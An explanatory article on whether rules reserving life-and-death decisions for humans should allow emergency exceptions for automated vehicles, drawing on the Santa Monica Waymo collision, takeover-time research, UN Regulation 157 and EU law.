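# Emergency exceptions to rules that require a human decision

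## Rules that reserve decisions for humans, and why emergencies strain them

A human decision requirement is a rule that a person, not a machine, must make a certain kind of decision. Such rules appear in international codes of ethics, data protection law and newer laws on artificial intelligence, and they tend to be strictest where lives are at stake. They suit decisions that allow time to think, such as whether to grant a loan or operate on a patient, but some life-and-death decisions do not allow that time. An emergency exception is a clause or settled practice that lets a machine act in those cases without a human decision.

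A crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is a simple example of the difficulty. The preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 in the morning, a 9-year-old girl got out of the last car in a queue near an elementary school. She hurried across the street from between that car and the large SUV in front of it. An empty driverless Waymo taxi was approaching in the other lane at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The first person on Waymo's side mentioned in the report is a remote agent in Michigan, who called 911 after the collision.

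According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. But the comparison is Waymo's own, and it starts the human driver in the same situation as the car, so it doesn't show whether a careful person would have passed a school at 17 mph at drop-off time. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it published its account in March.

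Suppose the law required a human to make every decision on which a life depends. A car that had to wait for someone's permission to brake would have hit the girl at 17 mph. Should the rule allow an exception here, and if so, on what grounds? This is an easy case, because few people would insist that a human do the braking when the car only has to stop in a straight line. The rule is under more strain in a dilemma situation, where every available action will seriously harm someone and the machine's action determines who is harmed.

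### What the rules require

The broadest of these rules is in UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its member states adopted in November 2021 and apply voluntarily. Paragraph 36 ends: "As a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems." The preceding sentence acknowledges that people may choose to rely on AI because it works better, but "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". Under paragraph 26, "final human determination should apply" to decisions that are hard to reverse or may involve life and death.

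These two paragraphs are not fully consistent. The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions without listing any, while paragraph 26 has no such qualifier. Paragraph 26 is also ambiguous. It concerns how to justify the choice of an AI system, so "final human determination" might mean that a person decides each case, or only that people make the final decision on whether to use the system at all. A car that brakes by itself for a child violates the requirement on the first reading but not on the second, because a person had already approved the car for the road.

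Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is binding law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. There is no exception for a shortage of time. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the outcome. This can help a rejected loan applicant, but it can't undo a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian.

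The article may change. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions and objects that the European Commission's proposed GDPR reform would abandon that structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop the Commission's change. The governments were still discussing a revised compromise on 27 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*.

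Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes remote biometric identification and AI in various regulated products. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

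For most systems, Article 14 requires that a human be able to intervene, but not that a human decide anything. Only paragraph 5 requires a human decision. When a remote biometric system identifies somebody, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it, citing late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

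### What the rules are for

Defenders of such rules give four main reasons. One is that particular cases need human judgement, because programmers can write rules only for circumstances they foresee. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes how a machine running on preset rules reaches a blind zone when its surroundings change beyond what those rules cover, and then depends on a person's flexible judgement. Another reason is dignity. UNESCO bases its Recommendation on the equal worth of each human being and holds that AI must never reduce the people who deal with it to objects. In life-and-death decisions, defenders argue from dignity that whoever puts a life at risk should be able to understand what a life is.

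The other two reasons are more practical. One is accountability. UNESCO's member states want to always be able to trace responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and Liu and Xu argue that responsibility becomes too vague to enforce once people give up control completely. The other is that machines make mistakes, which Liu and Xu say are usually caused by biased data, the limits of algorithms and unforeseen situations. They want a human able to catch the error before the harm becomes irreversible.

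A human can meet some of these concerns just by being present, but others require a deliberate decision, a choice made after weighing the options. Judging the case requires one, and respecting dignity probably does too. A driver who brakes by reflex has weighed nothing, and it is hard to see how a human reflex would have better respected the dignity of the girl in Santa Monica. Guarding against machine error doesn't require deliberation, since a person who is present, awake and quick can grab the wheel by reflex.

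Accountability requires the least human presence, at least on UNESCO's wording, because a company can be the legal entity that answers for the car, so nobody has to be in it. But Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, hold that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. On their view, someone who sits behind the wheel with no real chance to act is a poor person to blame.

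The lack of time in an emergency weakens some of the four reasons for requiring a human decision more than others. A person with too little time to weigh the case cannot exercise judgement about it, but may still provide a second check or be held responsible.

### Forms of human control

Human control comes in three forms, which differ in when the human acts. One is approval before each action, in which the machine proposes an action and takes it only if a human approves. The two-person check in Article 14 works this way. Liu and Xu recommend sorting decisions by risk. The machine would decide alone in routine matters and propose under human supervision in medium-risk decisions. In high-risk operations, such as robotic surgery or the use of autonomous weapons, it would only assist, and a human would make the final decision. Sorting by risk alone would require a human decision in an imminent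 crash, where the risk is among the highest and there is the least time for approval.

When a human supervises a machine and has the power to stop it, silence allows the machine to act instead of preventing it. The machine continues unless somebody uses an override, a human input that takes priority over what the machine is doing. This works well for slow processes. Liu and Xu, drawing on earlier work by Boardman and Butcher, describe oversight as the capacity to make informed choices *within adequate timeframes*. The time condition matters most, because the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. Liu and Xu concede that autonomous systems can run faster than people react, which makes direct supervision impossible.

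Under control through design, people settle beforehand what the machine may do and in what conditions, and nobody needs to act at the moment itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues build on two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven:

- *Tracking*: the system, including the people in it, responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Its behaviour should change when those reasons change, much as the mercury in a thermometer moves with the temperature and ignores the humidity.
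- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and what effects it may have. The supervisor of an automated car who does not know the traffic rules fails this test.

Neither condition requires a human decision at the moment of action. A self-driving car with nobody in it could meet both, if it slows for children because people care more about children than about punctuality, and if somebody at the company understands how well it does so. To make the idea usable by engineers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues extend the operational design domain, the car industry's term for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated system is meant to work. They propose adding moral limits to the technical ones, so that the domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. Their example is a hammer,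 which can be used as a weapon but ought not to be.

Liu and Xu use this third form when they discuss crashes. They say society should agree beforehand on whether a car should favour its passengers or a pedestrian, and neither the programmers nor the car should decide alone. This is hard to reconcile with their demand that a human have the final say in high-risk operations, unless a decision made years earlier counts.

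SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation, which show how these forms of control apply to cars. At Level 0 a human does all the sustained driving. Automatic emergency braking, which brakes without the driver's input when a crash is imminent, counts as Level 0 because it acts only for a moment. Level 1 adds sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, while the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must respond to a transition demand, the car's request to take back control. At Level 4, as the NTSB explains in its account of the Santa Monica crash, the car does all the driving within a restricted area or set of conditions, including stopping safely if something fails, and no driver has to take over. Level 5 removes the restriction. Waymo classes its taxis as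 Level 4, so any human control over them in the last second before a crash can come only through their design.

### Exception, scope and default

People often call a machine that acts alone an "exception" to the rule that a human must decide, but they may mean one of three things by it.

In a true exception, a rule covers a case but is not applied. For example, the two-person check in Article 14 does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national legislation. This exception is based on proportionality, not speed. UNESCO's "as a rule" is the closest that any of the three texts comes to an emergency exception, but it does not specify the conditions.

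A limit on scope means that the rule never covered the case. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) places motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I, and under *Article 2* of the Act only a few provisions, not including Article 14, apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. A driverless taxi on a European street therefore needs no exemption from Article 14, because vehicle regulations and, in many countries, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic govern it instead. Article 14 can still have an indirect effect, since the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* notes that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for civil aviation, another Section B field. Article 2 also excludes systems for exclusively military use, so a policy on autonomous weapons, such as that of the United States, cannot rely on the Act.

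A default is what a machine does while no human has decided, such as keeping its course, braking or stopping. Every machine has one, even if nobody chose it carefully. For a factory robot, the safe default is usually to stand still. An automated car that cannot continue and has no human to take over tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Continuing as before is also a default, and it is a bad one for a car moving at 17 mph with a child directly in front of it.

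All three descriptions could fit the braking in Santa Monica. A reader of UNESCO's paragraph 36 might call it a permitted exception, an EU lawyer would put a car like it outside Article 14, and an engineer would say that the car did what it does by default when something blocks its path. Each description needs a different defense. If the braking was an exception, the exception needs limits, or it will spread to cases where there was time to ask a human. If Article 14 doesn't cover the car, the braking still has to be judged under whichever rule does. If the braking was a default, somebody chose that default and can explain why.

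There are four main positions on whether the rule should yield in an emergency. The first is that it should, because a machine that can reduce the harm ought to act when no human can decide in time. The second is that no exception is necessary, because people have already made the decision through design, law or orders, and the machine only carries it out. The third is that machines must not make some choices, above all the choice of whom to harm, even when no human has time to make them. The fourth is that designers and operators should act beforehand, by preventing the emergency or giving the machine a safe way to stop.

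## How long a human decision takes and how much time a crash leaves

All four positions concern cases in which no human could have decided in time. Whether a crash is such a case depends on the time to collision, which is the number of seconds before impact if nothing changes speed or direction, and on how long a person needs to respond. That response time varies a great deal with whether the person is already driving, supervising a machine or watching a screen in another city.

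### From seeing a hazard to braking

Visual Expert, the website of the reaction-time researcher Marc Green, divides a driver's reaction into mental processing and movement. A driver who brakes for a child first has to notice something, recognise it as a child, realise that she is about to be in the way and choose a response. The driver then has to move a foot from the accelerator to the brake and press it. The brakes also take time to engage.

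How quickly a driver reacts depends mostly on what the driver expects. Drivers who know when and where a signal will come can move a foot to the brake in about 0.7 to 0.75 seconds. Drivers need about 1.25 seconds for a common signal that comes without warning, such as the brake lights of the car in front. Visual Expert gives about 1.5 seconds for a pedestrian who enters the lane. A car at 60 mph covers 132 feet (40 metres) in 1.5 seconds.

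These are rough averages, and urgency shortens them. The median driver responds in under a second when a traffic light turns yellow and the car is close to the stop line. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite earlier studies of real traffic in which fixed reaction times described braking poorly and looming described it better. Looming is the speed at which a gap is closing relative to the distance that remains. On this account, drivers brake once the accumulated signs of danger cross a threshold. So 1.5 seconds is a convenient figure for calculations but will be wrong for many individual emergencies.

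Drivers make a decision in that second and a half only in a thin sense, since they usually just do what they have done thousands of times before. Visual Expert does count the choice of a response as a decision, and objects to the habit of calling all the mental stages "perception time". *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automation, offers some indirect evidence that the decision is a thin one. In some scenarios only one response made sense, while in others drivers had to choose between braking and steering. After allowing for other factors, having to choose made no significant difference to how soon drivers acted. This evidence is weak, because the studies measured the time to the first input, and a driver can brake first and think afterwards. Still, comparing harm to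 one person with harm to another must take longer than choosing between braking and steering, and it is hard to see how it would fit into a second and a half.

### Taking back control from a machine

A driver who has handed control to a machine has more to do. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's request that the driver take over, or from the hazard itself, to the driver's first braking, steering or press of a button. Zhang and colleagues pooled studies that yielded 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, with averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

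Much of this spread reflects how urgently drivers had to respond. They took an average of 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most 8 seconds away or the experimenters had asked for the fastest possible reaction, and 3.95 seconds when a collision was at least 15 seconds away or there was no impending collision. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were one second faster the second time they had to take over, which suggests that experiments with several trials make people look quicker than they would be in their first real emergency.

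Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied 26 drivers under no time pressure, who either read a newspaper or monitored the system and took back control when the car signalled. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds in a simulated drive at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Stanton advised designers to accommodate the full range, not just the average driver. The same applies to a legal rule that relies on a human to step in, because it also has to work when the human is slow. Practice may help a little. *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* found that the transition times of 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco fell as they gained experience.

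Most of these figures measure when a driver first used the controls. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf's simulator study *What determines the take-over time?* (2015) showed that drivers can do this well before they understand the scene. The 89 drivers they analysed wrote texts or searched the internet on the central display of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. After about 26 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lanes at the last moment, revealing a broken-down vehicle. A convoy filled the lane to the left, so the drivers could avoid a crash only by braking.

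On average, the drivers looked at the road 0.69 seconds after the alarm and touched the wheel after 1.14 seconds. Neither time differed significantly between drivers who had been checking the road often and those who had looked up about once in the previous minute. But the most watchful group began to brake after 1.63 seconds and the least watchful after 2.31 seconds, and 15% of the most watchful group crashed, compared with 45% of the least watchful. All but two of the collisions were with the cars in the left lane. Apparently most of the drivers who crashed had reached the wheel soon enough but then steered into traffic they had not noticed.

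Zeeb and colleagues concluded that takeover time depends more on thinking than on moving, and that reaching for the controls is mostly a reflex. That reflex may still depend partly on attention. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers who were more aware of their situation were also quicker to look up and press the switch for manual driving.

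Drivers take much longer to understand the scene than to touch the wheel. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) cite an estimate of about 7 seconds for drivers who have been looking at something else. Regaining full control can take even longer. Banks, Shaw and Large, in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, cite a finding that drivers of partly automated cars needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily.

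Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommendations that a car warn its driver between 5 and 15 seconds before handing over control. In the studies they compared, drivers first touched the controls after about 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended warning left them about 6 more seconds. A longer warning isn't always better, because drivers may treat a very early one as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore want cars to predict how long each driver will need and adjust the warning to suit.

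Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 cars. They examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 seconds after the switch. A driver can therefore be in control for a second or more before the danger starts to recede. This doesn't show that the machine would have done better, because drivers tend to step in when a gap is already shrinking, and it would shrink a little further whether the driver or the machine braked.

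Almost all the experiments took place in simulators, so they may not reliably predict takeover times on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, less than half the figure in Zhang and colleagues' pooled studies. The drivers in those cars may have been unusually alert. Green, in *Takeover Time*, thinks the experiments make drivers seem faster than they would normally be, because participants know they are being tested, the sessions are too short for them to get bored or trust the car too much, and nobody tests drunk drivers. If Green is right, ordinary commuters some years from now could be slower than the published averages.

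A remote operator faces the same problem as a driver who has looked away, plus the delay while video reaches the operator and the command travels back to the car. For an operator who was not already watching that car, the takeover times above are probably a lower limit. Three seconds is therefore a fairly generous figure, but it is assumed rather than measured.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

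To judge whether an automated car should have avoided a crash, regulators need to say how fast a good driver would have reacted. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Annex 3 describes a simulated "competent and careful human driver". If this driver could have prevented a collision, the car is expected to prevent it too. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard.

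The annex offers two models of the driver. The first can only brake, and has these parameters:

- 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, starting, for example, when a vehicle that is cutting in has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane
- 0.75 seconds from that judgement to the start of braking
- 0.6 seconds for the braking to build up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s²

So the model driver does nothing for 1.15 seconds and reaches full braking at 1.75 seconds. The annex divides the response into perception, decision and reaction, but the "decision" stage is just a delay, because the model driver can only brake.

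*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper from the European Commission's research centre, criticises the regulation's original models because their drivers either do nothing or brake fully, whereas defensive drivers often slow down gently before an emergency. The paper's alternative became the second model in Annex 3. The driver in this model also has a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but starts to brake lightly when the gap begins to look unsafe. The braking stays at or below 4 m/s² while the risk is moderate and rises towards 6 m/s² as it becomes critical. The paper found that such anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable crashes.

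Neither model includes swerving. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) added an evasive lane change to one of them, which made the standard more demanding, especially where the two vehicles' speeds differed greatly. Zeeb and colleagues' experiment is a reason to be cautious about expecting real drivers to swerve, since they have to know that the next lane is empty.

### A child 25 metres ahead

The same kind of calculation works for pedestrians, whom Annex 3 doesn't cover. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a child steps out 25 metres ahead. The time to collision is 25 / 13.9 = 1.8 seconds. Suppose also that the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s² as soon as a person or a system applies them.

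From 50 km/h, the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop. That leaves 11.2 metres before braking must begin, which the car covers in 0.8 seconds. A driver who takes longer than that to start braking hits the child.

A surprised driver who needs 1.5 seconds travels 20.8 metres before braking and has 4.2 metres left. The speed at impact is the square root of 13.9² − 2 × 7 × 4.2, which is 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. A machine that starts braking after 0.3 seconds travels 4.2 metres first and stops about 7 metres short of the child. The car reaches the child 1.2 seconds before the remote operator, who needs 3 seconds, can act.

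| Who brakes | Delay | At 50 km/h | At 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine (assumed delay) | 0.3 s | stops 7 m short | stops 17.5 m short |
| Driver who expects the hazard | 0.75 s | stops 0.8 m short | stops 13.8 m short |
| Surprised driver | 1.5 s | hits at 42 km/h | stops 7.5 m short |
| Driver called back from automation | 2.25 s | hits at 50 km/h | stops 1.3 m short |
| Remote operator (assumed delay) | 3 s | hits at 50 km/h | hits at 30 km/h |

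Real brakes need a moment to reach full force. If that takes 0.6 seconds, as in Annex 3, every stopping distance at 50 km/h grows by about 4 metres. The machine still stops in time, but the driver who was expecting the hazard no longer does. The 0.3-second figure also applies only if the machine recognises the child at once. If it doesn't, its advantage shrinks or disappears. Crash statistics are needed to show how often that happens.

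Speed affects the result more than any other factor in the table. At 30 km/h the time to collision rises to 3 seconds and the braking distance falls to 5 metres, so even the average driver taking back control from automation can just stop in time. So whether a human has time to act depends partly on the speed someone allowed the car to travel at beforehand.

### What different deadlines allow

When a crash is less than about 2 seconds away, a person who is already driving can brake and may swerve. Nobody can approve the machine's action beforehand, and a supervisor can override the machine only if their hands and feet are ready and their eyes are on the road. Even a driver at the wheel cannot make a deliberate decision in that time, so a rule that requires one cannot be satisfied and can secure a human reflex at most.

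A transition demand under Regulation 157 gives a driver about 10 seconds, which is enough for most drivers to return to the controls and see what is around them. Zhang and colleagues discuss one earlier review that considered this adequate and another that found anything below 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver. In about 10 seconds, a driver can make a simple choice between familiar actions, such as braking or pulling over, and can veto something the machine is about to do, but probably can't also settle an unfamiliar moral question. Some drivers will miss the deadline, as the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers would have.

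With several minutes, a person can examine the information, ask a colleague and reconsider. That makes both approval before each action and a deliberate decision practical, although someone who trusts the machine too readily may still just agree with it. Lack of time is then a poor argument for an emergency exception, unless the person who has to decide is asleep or out of reach.

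## The case for letting the machine act

Nobody can make a deliberate decision in the last two seconds before a crash, but the car will still do something in that time. People who favour an emergency exception therefore argue that requiring a human decision at such a moment only determines what the car does when no human decides.

### The argument from the default

The argument runs as follows:

1. In some emergencies, nobody can make a deliberate decision in time.
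2. The machine does something anyway, namely whatever its default is.
3. So in those emergencies, a rule against acting without a human decision doesn't produce a human decision. It only selects the default.
4. Sometimes the default kills someone whom the machine could have saved.
5. The rule exists to protect people.
6. In those cases, the rule defeats its own purpose and should yield.

The conclusion applies only to emergencies in which steps 1 and 4 both hold. A bank's software can safely leave a loan application open until someone reads it, but a moving car can't safely wait for a person to decide.

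One objection relies on the view, common in moral philosophy, that killing is worse than letting die. According to this objection, a machine that waits merely lets the accident happen, while a machine that acts causes whatever follows. This might be persuasive if the machine were a bystander, but the car in Santa Monica was itself the danger. If it had kept its speed and hit the girl at 17 mph, few people would have said that it let her be hurt. The objection is stronger when a car could save one person only by swerving into someone who was otherwise safe.

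Step 5 is easier to dispute. If the rule exists to guard against machine error, a death that the rule causes counts against it. But some people defend the rule on grounds of dignity, and want no machine ever to weigh one life against another. They can accept such a death as a consequence of the rule without concluding that the rule has failed. This defense does little to support a ban on braking in a straight line, because such braking involves no weighing of lives. The argument from the default is therefore strong where the machine can avoid the collision, but incomplete where it would have to choose a victim.

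Step 4 only requires the machine's action to be better than its inaction, because no human alternative exists at that moment. A system that brakes far worse than an attentive driver can still do better than a car that keeps going. The argument can therefore justify letting a driverless car brake, but not removing the driver in the first place.

That earlier choice needs a comparison with human drivers. In 2016, Germany's transport minister appointed a commission of 14 lawyers, philosophers, engineers, executives and others to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Under the second of the 20 rules in its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the state may license an automated system only if it promises less harm than human driving.

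### A duty to admit self-driving cars

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair goes further and argues that human rights law can oblige a state to allow such systems. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that this requires a state to take reasonable steps against dangers to life that it knows about, as well as to refrain from killing people.

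Road traffic is one of those dangers. In *Smiljanić v. Croatia* (2021), a drunk driver with a long record of traffic offences ran a red light and killed a man. The Court found a violation of Article 2 because the authorities had known about the driver's record and had not done enough to keep him off the road.

Kirchmair extends this duty from dangerous drivers to safer machines. If automated cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, a state that forbids them is knowingly keeping a danger it could reduce. A law that required a human to make every life-and-death decision on the road would in practice forbid these cars. On this view, the state has to justify that requirement to the people who would have lived without it.

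The argument depends on the cars being safer, and even then it has limits. In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the Court held that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities. States also have some choice in how they meet the duty, so a government could answer Kirchmair that lower speed limits would save as many lives with less risk. That would be a poor defence of a ban on automatic emergency braking, because a country can have both the braking and the lower limits, but a better defence of a decision to delay driverless taxis.

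The German Ethics Commission reached a similar conclusion on ethical grounds alone. Under its rule 6, society may be morally required to introduce highly automated driving, especially automatic collision prevention, where it can reduce harm. But the Commission considered a legal obligation to *use* fully automated transport ethically questionable, because people would be submitting to the demands of technology. A duty to allow automated driving is therefore compatible with a right to keep driving oneself.

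### How sure the machine must be

A machine allowed to act without a human decision will sometimes act on a false alarm. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Anyone arguing for the exception therefore needs a way to compare the harm from false alarms with the harm the machine prevents.

Suppose that the system sees a possible threat, and let p be the chance that it is real. If the system does nothing, the expected loss is p × (loss if idle). If it acts, the expected loss is p × (loss if acting) + (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm). Acting is better when

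p × (loss if idle − loss if acting) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

Suppose that hitting a pedestrian at full speed has a loss of 100, that braking reduces the average loss to 20 by preventing some collisions and making others milder, and that braking unnecessarily has a loss of 5. If p is the probability that the car will hit a pedestrian unless it brakes, the system should brake when 80p > 5(1 − p), which means when p is greater than 5/85, or about 6%. At p = 10%, for example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, while braking has an expected loss of 2 + 4.5 = 6.5.

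A threshold of 6% may seem reckless. Among threats that only just reach it, the car would brake for nothing 16 times for every time that the danger was real. This is still the better policy on these numbers, because hitting someone at full speed is so much worse than stopping needlessly. But other numbers give other answers:

- If a false alarm costs 20 instead of 5, the threshold rises to 20%.
- If a false alarm is likely to kill someone, so that it costs 80, the threshold is 50%.
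- If braking comes so late that it reduces the loss only from 100 to 90, the threshold is 33%.
- If acting does as much harm as doing nothing, no probability justifies it.

The formula also measures everyone's losses on one scale, even though the people harmed by a false alarm, such as the driver behind, are often not the people the braking was meant to protect. Traffic law has always accepted putting some people at small risk to protect others, but this is much harder to accept when the false alarm itself could kill.

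The machine could instead ask a human and do nothing until the answer comes. Let q be the chance that the answer comes in time. To favour the human, assume that the answer is always right and that braking then works as well as if the machine had acted at once. Under these assumptions, waiting never causes a false alarm, and its expected loss is p × (q × 20 + (1 − q) × 100). As q falls to zero, this rises to p × 100, the expected loss from doing nothing.

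Between these extremes, the machine should act without waiting when p × (1 − q) × 80 > (1 − p) × 5. The threshold rises quickly as the human becomes easier to reach:

| Chance that a human answers in time | Act without waiting if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 100% | never |

The reasoning that supports the exception also limits it. A remote operator who needs 3 seconds cannot answer when the crash is 1.8 seconds away, so the first row applies. If the operator is at the desk and has several minutes, one of the last two rows applies, and the machine should nearly always ask. Real people also make mistakes, so waiting for them is less worthwhile and every threshold except the first is lower.

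### How traffic law makes room for the machine

Traffic law already lets machines act in these cases, though it seldom calls this an exception. The German Ethics Commission does use the term, leaving control with the vehicle "by way of exception" when there is no time to hand over to the driver. The Commission's Rule 19 requires the vehicle to enter a "safe condition" in an emergency without human assistance. The rule doesn't define this condition, and the Commission calls for a common definition.

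Other rules keep the exception small. Under rule 17, designers should make abrupt handovers to the driver almost unnecessary, so that manufacturers can't rely on a startled driver for safety. Rule 16 requires that it be clear at every moment whether the human or the system is responsible for control, and the vehicle should record handovers. Under rule 7, programmers must have the vehicle accept damage to property or harm to animals if this prevents injury to people. The Commission thus lets people settle some conflicts in advance, though it holds in rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question.

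The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules for most of Europe and many other countries, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times under Article 8(5). Read literally, these requirements could prohibit an emergency brake that works without the driver's consent, and they certainly seem to prohibit a driverless taxi. The parties responded with two amendments.

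Article 8(5bis), in force since 2016, covers systems that influence how a vehicle is driven. Such a system is compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The Convention itself therefore doesn't require an override for a system that meets the technical regulations.

Under Article 34bis, in force since 2022, a vehicle satisfies the requirement for a driver while it uses an automated driving system. The system must comply with national and applicable international technical rules and with national law on its operation. The article applies only in the country whose rules the system meets, so a driverless taxi allowed in one country is not automatically allowed in another.

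Neither article mentions emergencies or a lack of time. The parties changed what satisfies the driver's duty instead of suspending it for the last two seconds. This avoids disputes about when an emergency begins, but the Convention therefore sets no limit on what the machine may do in one and leaves that to the technical regulations.

### The clauses of UN Regulation 157

The United Nations wrote Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, for cars that drive themselves while a driver remains available. It divides control according to how much time is left:

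| Situation | What the system does | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event, such as a motorway exit | Issues a transition demand early enough to stop before the event if nobody responds | Take over |
| Unplanned event, such as roadworks or a lost load | Issues a transition demand on detecting it and keeps driving | Take over |
| No response to the demand | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand | Take over during the manoeuvre |
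| Severe failure of the system or vehicle | May start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once | Take over if possible |
| Imminent collision risk | Must carry out an emergency manoeuvre at once | Override, with one restriction |

The minimum risk manoeuvre normally slows the car gently to a stop. The system is still responsible for driving during the wait of at least 10 seconds, so the car remains under control even if the driver doesn't respond.

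In the last row, the regulation replaces the request with a duty to act without asking anyone first. An "imminent collision risk" exists when braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent the collision. In the emergency manoeuvre, the car may brake with full force and, where appropriate, swerve. The system must continue the manoeuvre until the risk has passed or the driver has switched the system off.

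The definition gives the emergency a clear starting point. A car travelling at v metres per second needs v² / (2 × 5) metres to stop at 5 m/s², so for an obstacle that isn't moving, the emergency starts v / 10 seconds before impact. For the child who steps out 25 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), it starts when the car is 19 metres away, 1.4 seconds before impact. The child example only illustrates the arithmetic, because Regulation 157 applies to roads that exclude pedestrians.

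The result shows that the emergency clause may matter only briefly. When the child steps out, braking at 3.9 m/s² would be enough, so the risk isn't yet "imminent" as the regulation defines it. It becomes imminent 0.4 seconds later, and after another 0.4 seconds even full braking can only make the collision less severe. A machine that reacts in 0.3 seconds could stop the car by braking at about 4.6 m/s², without an emergency manoeuvre.

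At 130 km/h, the regulation's top speed, the limit comes 3.6 seconds before the car would hit a stationary obstacle. Drivers can usually touch the controls within that time after an urgent request, but they may need about twice as long to understand the scene. So at every permitted speed, the machine's duty to act begins when a driver who has been reading can't be expected to judge what to do.

Paragraph 5.1.1 limits what the machine may do to prevent a crash. The system must avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". This covers the easy cases, in which the car can brake or has an empty lane beside it, but doesn't require the car to hit one person to spare another.

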